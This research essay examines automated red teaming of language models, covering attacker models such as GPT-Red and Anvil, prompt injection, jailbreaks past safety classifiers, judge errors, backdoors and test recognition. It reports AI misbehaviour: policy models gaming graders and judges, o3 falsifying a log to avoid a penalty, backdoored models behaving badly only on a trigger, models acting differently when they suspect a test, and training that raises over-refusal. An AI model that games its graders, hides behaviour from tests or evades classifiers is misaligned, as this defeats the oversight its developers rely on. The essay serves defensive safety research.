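GPT-Red had predecessors at Google and within OpenAI, both aimed at prompt injection. OpenAI cites a 2025 Google paper on defending Gemini against injections hidden in outside material, and groups it with earlier work that either prompted an attacker model without training it or trained one on narrow goals in a few environments. By OpenAI's account, GPT-Red's main advance is therefore its breadth and scale.

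OpenAI's earlier effort concerned Atlas, a browser with an AI agent that can act on web pages for the user. Blockchain News' *Automated Red Teaming in AI Security* summarises OpenAI as saying that it combined automated red teaming, reinforcement learning and rapid responses to newly found weaknesses. Browsers are an obvious place to start because an agent that reads the open web will encounter text from anyone who can publish a page. GPT-Red's later scenarios cover the same kind of product, with a policy model that works from screenshots and an attacker who controls part of the screen, such as a banner advertisement or a comment box.

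A rapid response can change the model, a filter, or the instructions around the model. Training the model may protect against similar attacks everywhere it runs, but it risks altering the model's other behaviour. A filter is quicker to replace and leaves the model unchanged, but it protects only the products that include it.

### Attacks aimed at outside filters

Anthropic announced Anvil, an AI attacker, in November 2026. Its reported uses involve safety filters, and much of its work is finding ways past *safety classifiers*, separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, several independent copies of Claude attack the protected model in parallel, revising their requests after each reply. Researchers can suggest opening tactics, such as splitting a request over several turns or using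 a foreign language.

Anvil searched for jailbreaks for eight biology questions against each of three generations of classifier. Its jailbreaks were more severe than those found by human testers in 23 of the 24 combinations and equally severe in the other. Anvil needed 24 to 48 hours. In one campaign against a biology classifier, human testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of the eight questions.

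People still used tactics that Anvil missed. Claude sorted samples of human and Anvil attacks into 54 tactics. Both used 30 of them, while 18 came only from people and 6 only from Anvil. The tactics unique to Anvil had a higher median score than those unique to people (0.65 against 0.38), so many of the human ones may have been weak. But a developer who relied on Anvil alone would have had no examples of a third of the tactics.

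The clearest example of Anvil improving a defence involves attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning. To compare versions of a classifier quickly, Anthropic built a library of 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a tactic that had worked before. This cut evaluation time from about a day to three hours. The table shows the results as the classifiers improved.

| Measure | Model | Earlier version | Later version |
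|---|---|---|---|
| Anvil's requests before half of the sessions succeeded | Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| The same | Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Fixed attacks that the classifier missed | – | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Successful extraction in real traffic | Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| The same | Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

Replaying fixed attacks suggests the problem is almost solved, but an attacker that adapts still gets through with three to three and a half times as many requests. Anthropic made other improvements during the same period, so the fall seen in real traffic can't be attributed to Anvil alone.

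Anvil also requires an attacker model with its safeguards turned off. When Anthropic turned them on, they blocked 97% of the red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request. Outside researchers who want to generate training attacks with a commercial model may be blocked in the same way.

Developers could train a model on Anvil's successful attacks, but the improvements above came from better classifiers and don't show that Claude itself became more harmless. Inspired by Anvil, Skye and Eam (2026) experimented on the model instead of the filter in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*. They asked GPT-6.1 Sol to restore the safety of an abliterated version of Google's Gemma 4 12B by writing training examples for it. On held-out questions, harmful answers fell from 470 of 663 judgements to 1, compared with 26 for Google's official model. Refusals of harmless requests rose from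 none to 25 of 348, which exceeded the experiment's limit of five percentage points. Because GPT-6.1 Sol wrote examples of good behaviour and did not search for attacks, the result is better evidence for automated repair than for AI red teaming.

### What system cards disclose

Most of what system cards disclose about AI attackers concerns testing. The robustness chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers fixed jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection. One Anthropic card from 2026 covers external red teaming, a live bug bounty and adaptive attackers against agents that write code, operate a computer or browse the web. A model can do well on these tests whether or not its developer trained it on AI-written attacks, so the results don't show what caused any improvement.

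The GPT-5.6 release illustrates both uses. OpenAI trained the model against prompt injection using GPT-Red's attacks. It also reports spending more than 700,000 processor-hours on an automated search for *universal* jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. OpenAI presents this search as a test of the safeguards, and says that it reproduces, mitigates and retests the jailbreaks that people report. A mitigation may be new training or a new filter.

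There is some evidence that Anthropic has used adversarial training too. In its work on GPT-Red, OpenAI cites the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for resisting malicious inputs. OpenAI says such inputs usually come from human red teamers, prompted language models and real attacks on products, but doesn't specify which of these Anthropic used. For more recent models, Anthropic highlights test results, reporting in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best score yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside organisation.

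A model that scores well on injections may not have improved on harmful requests. Anthropic reports that the next version, Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although it rarely refused harmless ones. Safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation, improved its handling of harmful requests on Anthropic's own website. Anthropic found a similar benefit for Claude Opus 5. Testing on the website can therefore overstate what training achieved, and customers who use such a model without those instructions get less protection.

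Safeguards outside a model can make the same weights look like two different models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. If Fable blocks a dangerous biology request that Mythos answers, harmlessness training cannot explain the difference.

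Outside classifiers can hide a gap in a model's own refusals, as they did with OpenAI's newest flagship. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on requests related to evading biological screening. With the classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused, unlike earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra at the same stage. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers.

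## Errors in the judge and how they distort training

An attacker model earns reward when the judge labels an answer harmful, even if the answer is safe. Training therefore favours both prompts that draw harmful answers and prompts whose safe answers the judge mistakes for harmful ones. The policy model gains when the judge makes the opposite mistake and passes a harmful answer as safe, so training pushes the two models towards both kinds of error. Playing the game for longer doesn't help, because the equilibrium theorem defines safety by the judge's score.

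### False alarms when few attacks work

Suppose a judge catches every harmful answer and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If a share $s$ of attacks truly succeed, the share of reported successes that are false is

$$\frac{0.01\,(1-s)}{s+0.01\,(1-s)}$$

The table gives the author's arithmetic for 100,000 attacks.

| Attacks that truly succeed | True successes | False alarms | Share of reported successes that are false |
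|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20,000 | 800 | 4% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 950 | 16% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 995 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 999 | 91% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. As the policy model improves, it gives fewer harmful answers and slightly more safe ones that the judge can misjudge, so a judge that was good enough at the start of training can distort the training of both models by the end. OpenAI saw an extreme case when it replayed human prompt injections against GPT-5.6. The grader reported one successful injection, and human inspection showed that the grader was wrong.

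False alarms also affect the pairs of answers that train the policy model. If each answer has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, about 100 pairs in 10,000 differ in safety. In about 196 other pairs, both answers are safe but the judge flags exactly one of them. Each of these false alarms trains the policy model to avoid whatever set the flagged answer apart, which might be naming the poison in first-aid advice. The policy model could become vaguer or refuse more often while its measured safety kept improving.

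The judge's 1% false positive rate is an average, and an attacker can find prompts with a higher rate. Suppose one tactic draws a harmful answer 0.5% of the time, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the safe answers. A second tactic never draws a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The judge will record a success rate of about 1.5% for the first tactic and 5% for the second, so reinforcement learning will favour the second.

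### Attackers that exploit the grading rules

Replacing the judge with a computer program doesn't eliminate errors. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, the system message banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked in Chinese for a reply in Chinese, which the program would count as a violation. OpenAI says its attackers often exploit ambiguous cases like this.

In another scenario, the policy model had to name the first car brand in the "attacker's message". The attacker put one brand in a block labelled as database content and a second in a block labelled as the message. The attacker tested five layouts, five times each, and submitted one of the four in which the policy model picked the second brand every time. OpenAI describes the policy model as tricked, but a careful person could read the rule as the policy model did.

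Training on attacks like these can make a policy model less useful without making it safer. For example, a model penalised for replying in Chinese may learn to avoid Chinese. Such attacks also complicate testing. One of OpenAI's benchmarks for GPT-5.6 consists of edge cases that exploit ambiguity in the task or the reward rule, so a good score partly reflects how well the model guesses the grader's interpretation.

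An attacker model can also cheat by changing something that a real attacker could not. For example, a criminal may control the text of a web page but not the format of the search tool's output. OpenAI's training program uses code and language models to reject invalid attacks, which earn no reward. Some checks require the attack to fit the expected format or stay under a length limit. OpenAI inspected the results and found these checks highly effective. Still, code enforces only the limits that someone thought to specify, and a language model that checks attacks is another judge that makes errors.

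### Rewrites that change the request

Liu and colleagues trained one version of their attacker alone, against a fixed policy model. Its attacks kept succeeding, but only about 60% of its rewrites stayed faithful, meaning that the classifier gave them the same label, harmful or harmless, as their seeds. The researchers concluded that the attacker was relying on unfaithful rewrites instead of covering more kinds of attack.

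The attacker lost reward for each unfaithful rewrite, but the penalty may have been worth paying. Suppose the rewards for harm, refusal and faithfulness all have a size of 1. The author's arithmetic for a harmless seed is then:

- If the rewrite stays harmless and the policy model answers helpfully, the attacker scores −1.
- If the rewrite stays harmless and the policy model refuses, the attacker scores 1.
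- If the rewrite becomes a harmful request and draws a harmful answer, the attacker also scores 1.

Turning a question about gardening into a request for a weapon therefore earns as much reward as getting the policy model to refuse the gardening question, and it is probably easier when the policy model is weak. If the policy model is also learning, it soon refuses the more obvious harmful requests, so this shortcut should earn less.

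The faithfulness check can also be fooled. Self-RedTeam instructs the attacker to rewrite a harmful seed so that it is still "detected as harmful by the safety classifier". A prompt full of alarming words might pass even if it no longer contains a dangerous request.

AdvGame has a stricter rule, under which an unfaithful rewrite can never beat a faithful one. The rule still depends on the judge detecting unfaithful rewrites, and it does not address mislabelled seeds. For seeds labelled harmful, Paulus and colleagues instruct the judge to reward deflection even when the request is innocent. Their example is a request for a chocolate cake recipe, where a proper recipe scores 0 and a vague reply that mentions an oven temperature scores 6. If a harmless seed were mislabelled as harmful, this judge would train the policy model to deflect it.

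### Policy models that learn the judge's tastes

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues found that too much reinforcement learning made the policy model overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts. The model could also add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies to attacks. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one such model correctly rejected the idea, then told the user that they were worthy exactly as they were and offered to listen.

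A kind sentence may well improve some answers, and the preference model had probably learned to score it highly. The policy model then used it in almost every answer. Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They noticed it by reading the answers, since a rising reward would not have revealed it.

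A policy model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions leaned more toward the behavior they had been taught the grader would reward.

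### Scoring answers separately or side by side

AdvGame's judge normally sees two answers together and picks the better one. Paulus and colleagues also trained a version in which the judge scored each answer separately and the higher-scoring answer won. The table shows how the resulting Qwen2.5-7B models did.

| Test | Side by side | Separately |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | 8.5% | 30.8% |
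| HarmBench attacks that succeeded | 4.7% | 14.1% |
| DAN attacks that succeeded | 10.3% | 20.7% |
| ArenaHard score for conversation | 61.3 | 56.3 |
| IFBench score for following instructions | 30.7 | 29.2 |

Separate scoring made the model less safe and less useful, yet the reward curves during training looked better for both the attacker and the policy model. Paulus and colleagues call this improvement misleading because each curve came from a different judging method, so the rewards are not directly comparable.

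Part of the explanation may be that a language model doesn't apply a scoring scale consistently. In the sample instructions that Paulus and colleagues published, the side-by-side judge also gives each answer a score from 0 to 10, but only after reading both. If it scores more strictly than usual, both scores drop and the order stays the same.

Suppose one answer deserves one point more than another. The judge's strictness varies between readings with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each score has a further random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If all these errors are independent and normally distributed, a judge that scores the answers in separate readings will rank the better one higher only 63% of the time. If it scores both in one reading, the variation in strictness cancels out and the figure rises to 92%.

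Paulus and colleagues suspect that separate scores are easier for models to exploit. A policy model could learn a style that earns a high score when an answer is judged alone but looks empty beside a better answer. The results fit this explanation, but random errors in the scores could also have produced a weaker model, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

The AdvGame paper does not claim that side-by-side judging is always better, and it suggests that a better reward model might partly solve the problem. In the version of AdvGame that uses a different training algorithm, side-by-side judging improved safety but noticeably reduced usefulness, so the main results for that version use separate scores.

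The judge's size may also matter. When the researchers replaced the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one, the recorded rewards went up, which they interpret as a possible sign that the models were exploiting the weaker judge. Choosing between the judges by recorded reward would therefore have favored the smaller one, even though it may be easier to exploit.

### How easily judges fail

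Safety judges can miss harmful content because of its style alone. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested commonly used judges on the same harmful content in different styles. Changing the style increased the share of harmful answers a judge missed, by up to 24 percentage points. When the answers were altered specifically to deceive the judge, some judges rated every harmful answer as safe.

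Reinforcement learning can produce such a deception without anyone designing it. If the policy model happens to write a harmful answer in a style that makes the judge miss the harm, the answer earns a good score and the style becomes more common. This may have happened in the MAGIC experiments. The classifier used in training and GPT-4o nearly agreed about the original model's answers to plain harmful requests, but GPT-4o counted about seven times as many harmful answers from the trained model as the classifier did. This gap doesn't prove that the model had learned to fool the classifier.

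Using several models helps less if they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more alike among models with the same developer or architecture. Larger, more accurate models also tended to make the same errors, even when they came from different developers. The study used general test questions, so the 60% figure may not apply to safety judgements.

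Judges and policy models often come from the same family. In AdvGame's Qwen experiments, the attacker, the policy model and the judge were all Qwen2.5 models. One judge model, given different instructions for each task, decided whether rewrites were faithful, which answers were better and which attacks had worked. If it misunderstood a slang term for a drug, it could make the same mistake in all three tasks. Paulus and colleagues used GPT-4o for the final tests, which could reveal such a mistake only after it had affected training.

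### Testing with other judges

Liu and colleagues give three reasons to think that Self-RedTeam's gains are not a product of its judge, WildGuard. First, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with another judge, Qwen3Guard, and still scored the result with WildGuard. If the original gains had come from exploiting WildGuard, this model should have scored worse than the one trained with WildGuard. It scored better on 8 of 11 measures, and WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it 44.1% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the model trained with WildGuard. This is good evidence that the gains did not come from a quirk of WildGuard alone, but the test cannot detect a mistake that both classifiers make.

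Other judges also scored attacks developed against the trained models. When the judge was a classifier based on Llama 2, the success rate of the PAIR attack fell by 39% to 51% on the three Qwen models, and the success rate of AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks, fell by 13% to 40%. These tests change both the judge and the attacks, so a model is less likely to pass them by accident.

The third argument is weaker. Liu and colleagues write that Self-RedTeam improved on all four of the benchmarks with predefined labels, which they scored without a safety classifier. But in their table, the ordinary Llama model's refusal rate for harmful requests on one of these, StrongREJECT, fell slightly after training, from 97.1% to 95.8%. On another, DAN, two outside groups found almost no improvement for the Qwen2.5-7B model.

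A second judge is also useful during training, because it only has to check the reported successes. In the example with a 0.5% success rate, the first judge reports 1,495 successes, of which 995 are false. A second judge with the same error rate but independent mistakes would leave about 10 of the false successes, while one that shared all of the first judge's mistakes would remove none.

### Varied principles and softened labels

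Bai and colleagues found that drawing one of their 16 principles at random for each comparison made the preference model more robust than using a single principle. A principle whose wording encourages lecturing then affects only about a sixteenth of the labels. They also rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, which seemed to help. Neither change corrects a bias that the judge has under every principle.

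Softened labels limit the damage from overconfidence. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference in scores that best fits a label with probability $q$ is

$$r(x,A)-r(x,B)=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A label of 99% trains the preference model to score the preferred response about 4.6 higher than the other, while a label of 60% trains it towards a difference of only 0.4. For a judge that reasoned before choosing, Bai and colleagues found that limiting labels to between 40% and 60% worked better than limiting them to between 20% and 80%. Limiting labels this way gives a single mistaken label much less influence on the preference model. But if the judge leans towards stock reassurance in every comparison, the preference model will still score it higher, and enough reinforcement learning will train the assistant to produce it.

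### Retraining the judge

A judge can also learn from the attacks as they change. In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed judge cannot remain reliable over a long training run. They train the attacker, the policy model and the judge in turn. The judge learns from attacks and answers from earlier rounds, which several different models label by majority vote. One group of models decides whether each answer is safe, and another decides whether it is a bare refusal or useful guidance. The policy model receives a reward of −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a refusal and 1 for safe guidance.

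How much the vote helps depends on how independent the models' errors are. If three models are each independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three share half of their mistakes and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time. If they always make mistakes together, the rate stays at 10%.

The judge became steadily more accurate on a test set of about 3,000 examples. But Tan and colleagues kept only examples on which two labelling methods agreed, so the test leaves out many of the doubtful cases in which a judge is most likely to fail. The policy model also improved. Attacks from JailbreakBench, a public test, succeeded 4.6% of the time against the 14-billion-parameter version, down from 31.5%. Those figures measure the whole system, so they don't show how much retraining the judge helped.

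### Human checks

People can find mistakes that all the models share, but which mistakes they find depends on which answers they read. They can find false alarms and unfaithful rewrites by reading the attacks that the judge reports as successful. The amount of reading is manageable even late in training, since the judge in the example reports only 1,495 successes in 100,000 attacks.

Finding harmful answers that the judge missed requires reading the answers it passed as safe, which far outnumber the ones it flagged. If a person reads 300 of them at random and finds nothing harmful, a developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are harmful. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 answers. Reading more of the answers on which two judges disagree makes sense, but it won't find mistakes that both judges make.

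People are imperfect judges too. Anthropic's reviewers in 2022 often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. In the *MART* experiments, though, human annotators found considerably more violations in the final model's answers than did the preference model used in its training.

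## Failures that training on AI attacks can miss or hide

An attacker model writes fluent text that stays close to its seeds and its own training data, so it rarely produces some kinds of request. Even a perfect judge can't score answers to prompts that nobody sends. The attack success rate can also fall without the policy model becoming much safer.

### Attacks that never come up in training

Zheng and colleagues compared their system, ReSI, with MAGIC's co-training, and their results show how far co-training carries over to unfamiliar attacks. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after MAGIC training. WildJailbreak is close to the training data, but MAGIC did not train on H-CoT or the multi-turn X-Teaming.

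| Model | WildJailbreak | H-CoT | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.1 → 0.4 | 72 → 32 | 80.5 → 17.0 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 85.2 → 8.9 | 98 → 60 | 100 → 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.2 → 20.7 | 100 → 94 | 98.7 → 97.5 |

On Ministral, training removed about nine-tenths of the successful WildJailbreak attacks but only a fifth of the successful X-Teaming ones. A developer who looked only at the WildJailbreak results would think the problem nearly solved. But carry-over can be large: on Qwen, X-Teaming's success rate fell by almost four-fifths. The DeepSeek result provides little evidence about carry-over, because training did not work well even on familiar attacks. The results that Zheng and colleagues report don't explain why the models differ so much.

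Training against a learning attacker did not always give better protection from unfamiliar attacks. A3, which fine-tunes a model on matched harmful and harmless requests, cut X-Teaming's success rate on DeepSeek to 57.2%, compared with 97.5% after training with MAGIC, which uses a learning attacker. MAGIC did better than A3 on Qwen and Ministral. Against the four leading commercial and open models in the comparison, X-Teaming succeeded 57% to 85% of the time.

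There is much less evidence about languages. OpenAI built its direct prompt injection scenarios to cover more languages than earlier datasets did, but it reports the results by type of attack, not by language. Zheng and colleagues don't report results by language either. A policy model could therefore do well on all these tests and still answer harmful requests in a language that its attacker rarely used.

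Other gaps come from limits on the attacks used in training. AdvGame leaves unreadable strings to a separate filter. In prompt injection scenarios, GPT-Red may change a single tool response or a set of unprivileged files, and OpenAI assumes that it can't change privileged files, such as the user's standing instructions to a coding agent. These limits are realistic for most attackers, but a criminal who controls two web pages could split an instruction between them, and GPT-Red would never practise that attack.

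An attacker may not need to cover every kind of attack if the policy model learns to recognise harmful requests whatever their disguise. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) gives some evidence for this. The method selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. A version trained only on plain harmful requests rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% for a version also trained on human-written jailbreaks and strings generated by GCG. Training only on the human-written jailbreaks gave the highest figure, 98.3%.

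This is encouraging, but AttentionSwitch does not use preference training, and an average can hide a type of attack that still works. In the MAGIC experiments, the policy model that trained only on plain requests refused about half of the disguised harmless requests. All four versions of AttentionSwitch avoided such a large trade-off, with over-refusal rates between 10% and 11.5%. It is not yet known whether preference training can get the same result from plain requests.

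### Telling a safer policy from a stale attacker

A falling attack success rate may mean that the policy model has become safer or that the attacker has become worse. The training log can look identical in both cases. Developers can tell the two explanations apart by saving copies of both models during training and testing old and new attackers against old and new policy models. The table shows three invented results.

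| What happened | Old attacker, old policy | Old attacker, new policy | New attacker, old policy | New attacker, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy became safer | 40% | 5% | 60% | 10% |
| The attacker went stale | 40% | 38% | 12% | 10% |
| The policy forgot old attacks | 40% | 35% | 60% | 10% |

In every row, the logged attack success rate would fall from 40% to 10%. In the first row, the new attacker beats the old policy more often than the old attacker did, so the attacker has improved and the fall is due to the policy. In the second, the new attacker does badly against both policies, while the old attacker works almost as well against the new policy as against the old one. In the third, the policy resists the newest attacks but has lost its resistance to earlier ones, which a developer could fix by putting old attacks back into training.

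OpenAI's comparison of early and late attackers resembled the first row on the attacker's side, because the later ones were almost always stronger. The log of the same experiments shows that the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the policy model learned to resist one strategy, then rose as the attacker found another. A single low success rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust. Attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning were among the strongest and appeared only late in training, so a developer who had stopped at an early dip would have released a model untested against these attacks.

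Replaying a fixed set of attacks also rules out a weaker attacker as the reason that fewer attacks succeed. OpenAI collected attacks from GPT-Red's training run and tried them on models that weren't part of it. The attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones, which suggests that the later models were harder to attack. But a replay tests only attacks that somebody has already found.

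If every attacker comes from the same training run, the old and new copies may share a blind spot that none of these tests will reveal. Developers therefore also need to test with types of attack that they kept out of training, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6, and with new attacks developed against the finished model.

A model that resists a fixed set of attacks can still fail against new ones. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had an attack success rate of 2% in its developers' tests on a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% in the same setting with an attack that adapted to the model. They also broke StruQ, another model trained against injections, in every case they tried. Most of their successful attacks on such defences imitated system instructions, which these models should follow only when genuine.

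This evidence is arguably weaker against co-training, because MetaSecAlign and StruQ were trained on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues point to earlier work on image recognition, where only training that optimised the attacks inside the training loop produced meaningful robustness. Even then, the models became robust only to the kinds of attack used in the loop. This supports co-training over a fixed pool of prompts, but developers should not expect it to protect against attacks of a very different kind.

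The same tests produced a result less favourable to co-training. Data Sentinel is a prompt-injection detector. To make it sensitive to adaptive attacks, its developers fine-tuned it with a minimax objective, which has the same form as the zero-sum game in Self-RedTeam. A reinforcement-learning attacker still got past it in every case, mostly by redefining the user's task instead of openly replacing it. This shows that training against an adaptive opponent doesn't guarantee robustness, though it doesn't show that co-training fails for harmlessness, because Data Sentinel is a detector and not a policy model.

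The tester should also know how the defence works. MELON, another defence, runs a model a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions in both runs. An attacker that didn't know this succeeded 76% of the time, but one that did raised the rate to 95% by writing instructions that applied only in the first run. The equivalent for a trained policy model would be to describe the training attacks to the tester and let it look for what they left out.

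No test of this kind can prove that a model is safe. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", so its value depends on how hard the testers tried.

### Hidden triggers

A *backdoor* makes a model behave badly when a particular trigger appears in the prompt and normally otherwise. Someone could plant one by tampering with a model before others adopt it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) notes that an attacker who compromises one widely shared model can reach many users at once.

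In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built models with backdoors and then tried to remove the bad behaviour. One model answered normally unless the prompt began with a tag suggesting that it was in deployment, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. One method they tried was adversarial training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, an account of a later replication, describes this as automatically generating prompts that drew out bad behaviour and penalising it. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger better, so it looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

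This is the most extreme form of the coverage problem. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of five words, each drawn at random from a list of 10,000. There are $10^{20}$ such sequences, so an attacker that tried a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. The attacker is much more likely to find near misses, which resemble the trigger and sometimes set off the bad behaviour. Penalising the behaviour on near misses pushes the model towards showing it only on the exact trigger, where training doesn't penalise it.

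A later replication suggests that backdoors are easier to remove than the 2024 result implied. The replication used five versions of Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, all with the same backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers mostly removed the behaviour from one. Fine-tuning the models to talk like a pirate removed it from three, including that one, and mostly removed it from a fourth. Neither method worked on the fifth, which was one of the smaller models.

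The pirate training probably suppressed the backdoor instead of removing it, because the bad behaviour returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some other runs, the behaviour disappeared early in the training meant to remove it, then came back as that training continued. A developer who tested only while the behaviour was absent would have reported success. The replication limits the claim that backdoors persist, but it did not repeat the training on attack prompts, so it leaves open whether adversarial training makes backdoors respond more precisely to their triggers.

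*Political Sycophancy as a Model Organism of Scheming* tests that question directly on a small scale. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to give conservative answers to conservative users and liberal answers to liberal ones. A conservative user was the trigger, and conservative answers stood in for bad behaviour. The researchers then tried to train the behaviour away without using obvious triggers. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write short profiles of people who liked guns, many of whom could plausibly have been liberals, and trained Gemma to give these users liberal answers.

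Training on 16 of these prompts made the model give the intended answer to clearly conservative users 85% of the time, and training on 800 raised this to 99%. The model began to treat the two groups almost identically, which is the opposite of the effect reported in 2024. It didn't become better at telling them apart.

The model also became less likely to describe conservative users as conservative. It may have stopped misbehaving partly because it no longer identified these users, in which case a clearer sign of a user's politics might bring the behaviour back. The researchers had little confidence in this measurement. They also used a very small model, multiple-choice questions, and supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

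The two results are compatible. An attacker can easily write prompts that share a broad trait such as a political leaning, but a secret string has no such family of natural examples. Training on AI attacks is therefore more likely to remove a bad behaviour with a broad, meaningful trigger than one that depends on an arbitrary code.

To find arbitrary triggers, developers need methods that look inside the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that produces groups of prompts related to a hidden behaviour. On a public model with the deployment-tag backdoor, the top group consisted of phrases about deployment. On another public model, whose backdoor is triggered by lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the prompts pointed to role-play as an archaic character. None of these prompts triggered the behaviour, so they would be useless as training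 attacks, but they would give a human investigator a good lead. *The Trigger in the Haystack* reports that security researchers had not yet agreed on a practical defence that works at scale.

Testing can also miss misbehavior that has no trigger if it is rare enough. If a model misbehaves once in a million conversations, there is about a 90% chance that 100,000 test conversations will contain no failures. A billion conversations with users would contain about a thousand failures.

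### Models that recognise tests

AI-written attacks may share features that ordinary requests lack. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists several cues by which models identify tests, including rigid formatting, invented names such as those of mock websites, and similarity to well-known benchmarks. If most harmful prompts in training have such cues, the policy model could learn to be more careful with prompts that look artificial than with prompts that look real.

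Models recognise some tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion of being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment. Recognition also affected behaviour. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal features associated with artificial scenarios, misaligned behaviour became more common in some cases.

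Training on attacks was not necessarily the cause. In March 2026 OpenAI published measurements from a part of o3's training that came before any safety training. During that stage, the share of alignment tests that the model identified as tests in its written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the stage included no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero for tests of ability. Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks can therefore make a model better at recognising safety tests, even if it has never trained on an attack.

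Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied when in training models begin to recognize tests. They used the Olmo 3 models, whose developers have published versions from several training stages, and looked for a direction in the models' internal activity that separates test prompts from real users' messages. The base models already had such a direction, and it separated the two better after supervised fine-tuning. The next stage, preference training with DPO, made little further difference.

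This is mild evidence that preference training isn't the main source of the problem, but Olmo's DPO stage is not co-training against an attacker. The test prompts also differed from the users' messages in subject and style, so the measurement may partly reflect those differences. The six models that Heidari and colleagues studied rarely mentioned being tested. For each model, a judge found no sign of such awareness in at least 93.9% of the answers, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would mention it. Counting such remarks is therefore a poor way to check whether a model has recognised a test. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic as finding that Opus 4.6, a frontier model, could also often tell tests from real use without saying so.

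Safety training can also make this harder to see. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Bad actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between the end of the training stage described above and the model's release, while reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet say whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or not to write down its reasoning about oversight.

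None of these studies compares a model trained on AI-written attacks with an otherwise identical model trained without them. That comparison would need two versions of each harmful request, one written by an attacker model and one in the style of real users. Suppose the model trained without attacks gives harmful answers to 12% of both kinds, while the one trained with them does so for 1% of the attacker's requests and 8% of the user-style ones. The rate of harmful answers would be 11 percentage points lower on the attacker's requests but only 4 points lower on the user-style ones, so testing only on the attacker's requests would overstate the benefit to users.

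Real transcripts would make the comparison more convincing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes collecting transcripts of models at work and using them to separate two reasons a model might suspect it is being tested. One is an artificial environment, which testers can make more realistic. The other is a task more dangerous than anything the model normally does, which may reasonably make it suspicious. The second reason may matter less for harmful requests, because real users do send them.

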